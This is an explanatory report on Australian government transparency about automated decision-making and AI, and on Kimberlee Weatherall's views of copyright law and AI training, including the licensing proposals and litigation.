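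The Attorney-General's Department received 41 public submissions and 20 survey responses, and held eight roundtables. Its summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, reports support for clear explanations, review rights, monitoring and audits, with exemptions only in exceptional circumstances. None of the survey respondents wanted looser rules for automated systems than for human officials, although 20 volunteers are weak evidence of public opinion. The department said it would use the responses to implement the royal commission's recommendation for a consistent framework. It had earlier said that work on the framework would inform its thinking on the commission's recommendation for an oversight body.

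### Mapping automation in New South Wales

Applying rules to every automated system requires knowing where the systems are. Weatherall, Henman and colleagues tried to find this out in New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, with funding from the state's Ombudsman. For *Automated decision-making in NSW* (2024), they surveyed state agencies and local councils in 2023, searched the documents these bodies had published, and interviewed public servants for a few case studies.

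The 77 state departments and agencies that responded reported 136 systems, including those still in planning or trials. Over three years, they expected to add about half as many systems as they already had in use. IDM's *NSW State and Local Governments on Automation Overdrive* reports that 46 of the 77 used automated decision-making or planned to, and that 14 of the 35 councils that replied reported another 77 systems. The Ombudsman's published list, which drew mainly on the researchers' data, contains 275 systems. The most common type guides an official through a decision without replacing them.

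These figures are good evidence that automation is widespread, but they do not reliably measure how much there is. Participation was voluntary, and the bodies that replied may differ from the rest of the state's more than 300 agencies and 128 councils. Individual systems are also hard to separate from one another, which is why ADM+S described the work as "a mapping, not a counting". The totals do not measure harm either, because a chatbot that gives out opening hours would count the same as Robodebt.

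The federal government has no public equivalent. Its Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets rules for how departments use technology, surveyed federal agencies about ADM in 2023, but Weatherall and colleagues reported in 2024 that it had not released the findings.

### Looking for transparency statements

The federal government did introduce a policy on AI. From February 2025, most federal departments and agencies had to publish a statement on how they use AI. The 2024 parliamentary submission had predicted that the policy would not do enough. Apart from publishing the statement, agencies were firmly required only to appoint an accountable official. They did not even have to find out what AI they were using, whereas Canada required structured risk assessments.

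Weatherall and two co-authors then checked how many agencies had these statements. Their early account, *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* (Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall, 2025), reported that only 29 of 224 agencies had statements that were easy to identify, and that a deeper search found 101. The figure of 29 probably makes the agencies look worse than they were. It came from a program that ran Google searches and extracted text, and the researchers later explained that the program could not read some types of page and file.

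In the full, more careful study, *AI Transparency in Practice* (2026), Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair searched each agency's website with a program and by hand, then compared the results with a list from the DTA. They found 110 statements, some of them voluntary, and none for 100 other entities. They then removed the entities that the policy clearly did not cover, such as courts and intelligence agencies. This left 30 that were "potentially" in scope, including the Reserve Bank and the agency that runs the national disability insurance scheme.

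This does not show that all 30 agencies breached the policy. The DTA considered 92 agencies bound by the policy and all of them compliant, and Region (2026) reported that the DTA regarded some of the 30 as out of scope. A search can also miss existing statements. The researchers first overlooked the Bureau of Meteorology's, probably because the bureau was moving to a new website. The DTA's list of 92 was also flawed, as it included a preventive health body that had closed in 2014. Still, the public could not tell which agencies had to comply, because the DTA had published neither its list nor links to the statements.

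The researchers also read all 110 statements, and this evidence is stronger because it does not depend on which agencies were in scope. Five statements did not make clear whether the agency used AI. Fourteen did not address human oversight, including seven from agencies that used AI. Another 19 more or less repeated the DTA's wording. The Treasury, for example, wrote that it does not use AI in ways that the public may interact with or be significantly affected by "without human intervention". This could mean that the public never encounters the AI, that the effects are minor, or that they are significant but an official checks the result. Weatherall and colleagues blamed the standard for combining separate questions, and recommended that agencies answer each one. They praised IP Australia, which registers trade marks, for describing an automated tool that checks them and deals directly with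 the public.

The Digital Transformation Agency now links to the statements from one page, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, as the researchers had recommended, but it does not validate them. A revised policy, in force since December 2025, requires agencies to assess their uses of AI and keep a register of those in scope. Agencies do not have to describe the register in their statements, and the study found no consequences for an agency that fails to comply.

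Better statements would still leave out a system like Robodebt, because they only have to cover AI. An agency could comply fully without mentioning a calculation that affects hundreds of thousands of people. A separate review by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the federal privacy and information regulator, examined automation in general. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the OAIC checked the websites of 23 agencies in October 2025 and found that none had published guidelines or policies on using ADM. Information Age's *Govt agencies fall short on automation transparency* adds that two were probably using it without proper disclosure.

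### The law from 10 December 2026

The Privacy Act's new disclosure duties are broader in that they extend to ordinary software, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. Gliddon and Pollock (2026) explained in *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation* that an organisation's privacy policy must also set out the kinds of personal information its programs use and the kinds of decisions involved. In September, the OAIC published material to help organisations comply (*New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*, 2026).

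A scheme like Robodebt would therefore have to appear in a privacy policy, but the policy would probably say only that the department uses income data to identify overpayments. Readers could not tell from that whether the system calculated overpayments correctly. Weatherall and colleagues made the same criticism before the duties became law, predicting that such general information would be "unlikely to provide much assistance" to anyone trying to understand a particular result.

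The federal framework for automated decisions is meant to do more, but it remains a plan. In July 2026, three years after the royal commission reported, the Australian Government still listed it among its AI safety priorities as something to "develop", with the Attorney-General leading the work. The independent member of parliament Kate Chaney had published her own proposals that March. *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney, 2026) defines the subject as broadly as the ADM+S researchers do, to include any decision that an automated process materially influences. Until the new framework takes effect, agencies can go on automating decisions under the existing Acts, with whatever safeguards each Act contains.

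## What does Weatherall say about copyright and AI training?

Weatherall thinks Australian copyright law fails both creators whose work has already gone into AI models and developers who would like to train models lawfully in Australia. Weatherall also points out that protecting copyright does not necessarily protect creators, because many do not own the copyright in their work. Weatherall expressed these views in a radio interview in August 2025 and a short comment in July 2026, and did not endorse a particular copyright reform in either.

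### How training can infringe copyright

To train a language model, a developer downloads and stores a huge number of texts. Software then works through them and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next word more accurately. The stored files are plainly copies, and the copyright owner has the exclusive right to make copies. A company that saves a whole novel on a server in Sydney without permission has therefore probably infringed copyright, unless an exception applies. Whether the finished model also contains copies of the texts is a difficult question.

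The law firm CBP (2025) explains that copyright protects against reproducing a "substantial part" of a work, and that courts consider how important the copied part is. A folder of complete books easily meets this test, but a model's output often will not, because imitating an author's style is not infringement. A novelist's best claim is therefore usually about the copy of their book on a company's server, which they cannot see.

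Australia's main copyright exceptions, called fair dealing, cover a fixed list of purposes, such as research or study, criticism, parody and news reporting, which does not include training a commercial model. The American exception, fair use, is broader and has no fixed list, so a developer there can argue that training qualifies. Thomson Reuters' *Copyright and AI* advises companies in Australia to be especially cautious for this reason. Australia also allows some temporary copies that a technical process requires, but its courts have not yet applied those provisions to AI, and a dataset that a company keeps for months is hard to call temporary.

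A text and data mining exception would let anyone copy works for computer analysis, including AI training, without permission. According to the law firm Allens (2025), copyright owners who make their work lawfully accessible cannot charge an extra royalty for mining it under the European version. An AI company would still have to buy an e-book, but it would not need a separate licence to train on it. The exception requires lawful access, so it would not cover a company that downloaded the book from a pirate site. European owners can also opt out of commercial mining.

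### A law that serves neither side

In the 2025 interview, Weatherall said companies had trained the big models without permission, mostly overseas, and that some had used Books3, a database that includes pirated books. An Australian novelist who found their book in Books3 would seem to have a good case, since Australian copyright law has no exception for AI training. But Weatherall warned, as the ADM+S Centre reported, that anyone who sued in Australia would face an overseas defendant and have trouble enforcing the judgment.

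The novelist's case might not even reach judgment. Thomson Reuters explains that copyright law is territorial, so Australian law covers copying in an Australian data centre but generally not in an American one. The novelist could instead sue over the finished model when it reaches Australia. The photo agency Getty Images made a similar claim in England against Stability AI, which makes an image generator, and lost in November 2025. The judge held that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's photographs. Australian courts do not have to follow that decision, but it is discouraging for creators.

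Australian copyright law clearly applies to a developer who wants to train a model responsibly in Australia, and its exceptions are narrow. Obtaining every licence could be impossible because, in Weatherall's words, "There is no central system for doing so." If a dataset contained work by a million copyright owners and each negotiation took an hour, one lawyer would need more than 500 years to finish. The present law is therefore hardest on the developers most willing to obey it, while a company that has already trained its model abroad can sell it in Australia.

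ABC News also reported Weatherall's view that the laws have not kept up with AI. Not everyone accepts that licensing is impractical. Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, argued in November 2026 that AI companies were refusing to deal with suppliers even though they would have far fewer of them than supermarkets, Spotify or Netflix, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). APRA AMCOS, which licenses music for songwriters and publishers, says no major AI platform has asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years.

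These replies are good where an organisation already manages the rights. Spotify can offer millions of songs because it deals with record companies and bodies like APRA AMCOS instead of with every musician. Nobody manages the rights to most blogs, forum posts and amateur photographs, so Weatherall's point still applies to much of the web. The lack of requests to APRA AMCOS suggests that AI companies have not tried very hard, but companies that train overseas had little reason to ask for an Australian licence.

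### Protecting creators and protecting copyright

In July 2026 Weatherall responded to the speech in which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Office of AI. Albanese had promised to protect Australian creators, and Weatherall told the University of Sydney that this is "not necessarily the same as" protecting copyright. Many creators have no copyright to protect, she said, "because they've assigned it away or they never had it".

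Suppose a writer sells a publisher the copyright in ten children's books for a flat fee. Years later, an AI company pays the publisher $50,000, or $5,000 a book, to train on them. The writer can't refuse the deal and receives nothing unless the original contract promised a share. If the company had copied the books without asking, only the publisher would have had a claim for infringement. Stricter copyright law might raise the publisher's price to $100,000 without changing the writer's position.

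Staff journalists often don't own the copyright in their work, because it usually belongs to their employer from the start. Illustrators may own their drawings but not the style that customers pay for, so they can lose work to a model that imitates their style without infringing any copyright.

To help these people, Parliament would have to give creators something they keep after selling the copyright, such as a share of any payment for AI training. Australia already does this for visual artists, who are entitled to 5% of the price of many commercial resales of their work and cannot sign away that right.

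Academic publishing is a clear example of the gap between creators and copyright owners, and Weatherall has written an article on who owns the copyright in Australian research publications. Researchers commonly assign the copyright in a paper to the journal's publisher, usually for no payment. If the publisher then licenses its journals for AI training, the researchers may earn nothing from that either.

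Researchers also need to use other people's work, and Weatherall said that questions about the research use of data "often get forgotten". A historian might want to use software to trace how 100,000 newspaper articles have described drought since 1990. The exception for research or study might cover this, but it suits copying a chapter much better than copying an archive. The historian's position would be even weaker if they shared the dataset so that others could check the results.

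The EU has a separate text and data mining exception for research organisations, and copyright owners cannot opt out of it. Australia could do the same and still make commercial developers pay. The government's short statements on text and data mining do not distinguish research from commercial use, which tends to support Weatherall's complaint.

### How the government's position moved

The Productivity Commission raised the idea of a text and data mining exception in its August 2025 interim report. Creators objected strongly. Allens reported that on 26 October the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, said the government would "not be entertaining" one. The government turned to licensing instead. In *Copyright and AI*, Milicevic and Giles (2025) listed three options: a scheme set by statute, a scheme run by collecting societies (bodies that license works and collect fees for many owners at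 once), and voluntary deals.

The Commission became more cautious too. In its final report in December 2025, it recommended monitoring AI and copyright for three years before deciding whether the law needed a review. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative industry groups, calls this a three-year delay before establishing exemptions, which makes it sound as if the Commission had already decided to have them.

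In April 2026, the government still said it was "not considering" an exception, in a statement quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026). But by July, according to *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026), AI companies including Anthropic were offering billions of dollars in data centres in return for permission to train on Australian work, and the governing Labor Party was divided. The companies also proposed a fund for creators, which met resistance, according to *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026).

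In a July speech quoted in AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026), Prime Minister Albanese said no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control", including control over the price, and that anything less was theft. Weatherall was less impressed than many. She said the speech "does not progress us very far" because Albanese had also signalled that he wanted investment from the leading AI companies. She expected the government to need solutions that served all of these goals, and described copyright as still "watch this space".

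This proved to be a good reading. On 15 September, the independent senator David Pocock tabled confidential consultation documents titled "AI on Australian Terms". They set out two options, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026):

- **Minimum deals:** once an AI company had made deals with enough rights companies, it could train on any other Australian material that was not digitally protected.
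- **Collective licences:** AI companies would sign deals with collecting societies and similar bodies, which could also license the work of people in the same industry who were not members.

Under both options, creators who objected would have to "digitally protect" their work. In November, Australasian Lawyer described one option as a contribution to a central fund for creators. The fund may be a way of distributing the collective payments, or the proposal may have changed.

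Michaelia Cash, the opposition's spokesperson on legal affairs, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". That fairly describes the minimum-deals option for creators outside a deal, because companies could train on their work without paying. It fits collective licensing less well, since the societies could in principle pay non-members too. But either option would make training the default, which is hard to reconcile with Albanese's promise that artists would have control over price. Labor said it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation.

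Digital protection may also be weaker than it sounds. A novelist can put a technical block on their own website, but it won't protect pirated copies of their work on other sites.

### The case for and against changing the law

AI companies argue that individual agreements with creators would be impractical, and Weatherall's remarks about licensing lend this some support. The companies can also point to expected investment in data centres, which Australasian Lawyer puts at $150 billion over the next decade. OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly said in September that the company "isn't ready" to discuss training in Australia while the copyright barriers remain.

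Not all of that money depends on copyright, however. The investment most at stake is in training, which is only part of what data centres do. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to lease part of a proposed data centre hub in Queensland, and Information Age reported that the company is expected to run its Claude models there but not train them unless the law changes.

Creators start from the AI training that has already happened, which the novelist Anna Funder, who teaches at the University of Sydney, called "the biggest act of copyright theft in history". The best support for that description is the Books3 dataset, because the books in it were pirated. "Theft" is harder to apply to a company that bought books and trained on them in the United States. In 2025 an American judge ruled that training on books could be fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The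 developer in that case, Anthropic, then settled with authors for $1.5 billion.

Many rights holders oppose a compulsory licence almost as much as an exception, because an owner who cannot refuse has little power to bargain. The Digital Creators Coalition told Albanese that licensing markets were still developing and that no market failure justified the government's proposals. It also argued that the proposals would break Australia's free trade agreement with the United States. Sims wanted companies to negotiate or go to court, and suggested that overseas owners might challenge the proposals under the constitution, which requires the Commonwealth to pay "just terms" for property it acquires.

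### Which problems would each approach solve?

| Problem | Present law | Mining exception | Collective licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas companies have already copied a creator's work | A claim that is difficult to bring and enforce | No help | No help unless the scheme covers past or overseas training |
| A developer wants to train lawfully in Australia | Must find and pay each owner | Solved | Mostly solved, for a fee |
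| A creator does not own the copyright | No help | No help | No help unless the scheme reserves a share for creators |
| A researcher wants to analyse a large collection | Uncertain | Solved if it covers research | Possible, but the researcher may have to pay |

A copyright exception would help developers and researchers the most but do nothing for creators. Collective licensing could help all three groups, depending on its details. Weatherall's concerns would probably be best met by combining collective licences for commercial training, a guaranteed share of the payments for creators who have sold their copyright, and an exception limited to research. Weatherall has not proposed this combination, and it would not satisfy artists who don't want their work used for training at all.

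Overseas training is the hardest problem to solve because Australia cannot easily regulate copying in another country. It could set conditions for selling a model in Australia, such as disclosing the training data or paying into a fund. In November 2026, a parliamentary committee on AI recommended training-data transparency, which would at least help creators find out whether they had a claim. The committee also wanted payment to be "easier and fairer", with strong penalties for companies that do not comply. But *AI is learning from creators’ work* (Bansal, 2026) says that recommendation refers to companies training models in Australia, so it would miss most of the training that Weatherall described.

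The courts may soon examine the current law. On 20 November the law firm Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Meta and Google. Bansal points out that this conflicts with the move towards payment schemes, which assume that developers may train on works if they pay, while the class action would argue that they needed consent. Even if the class action succeeded, the works might remain in the models. Eduardo Velloso, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, said that removing data from a trained model is technically very difficult, so money is the more realistic remedy.

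Copyright was still unresolved when the government announced its AI standards in July, as Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) noted. Bansal expects draft copyright legislation early in 2027, about when the government hopes to make the standards law. The government had released no legislative text by early November and has not decided whether companies that train in Australia will need a creator's permission or only have to pay.
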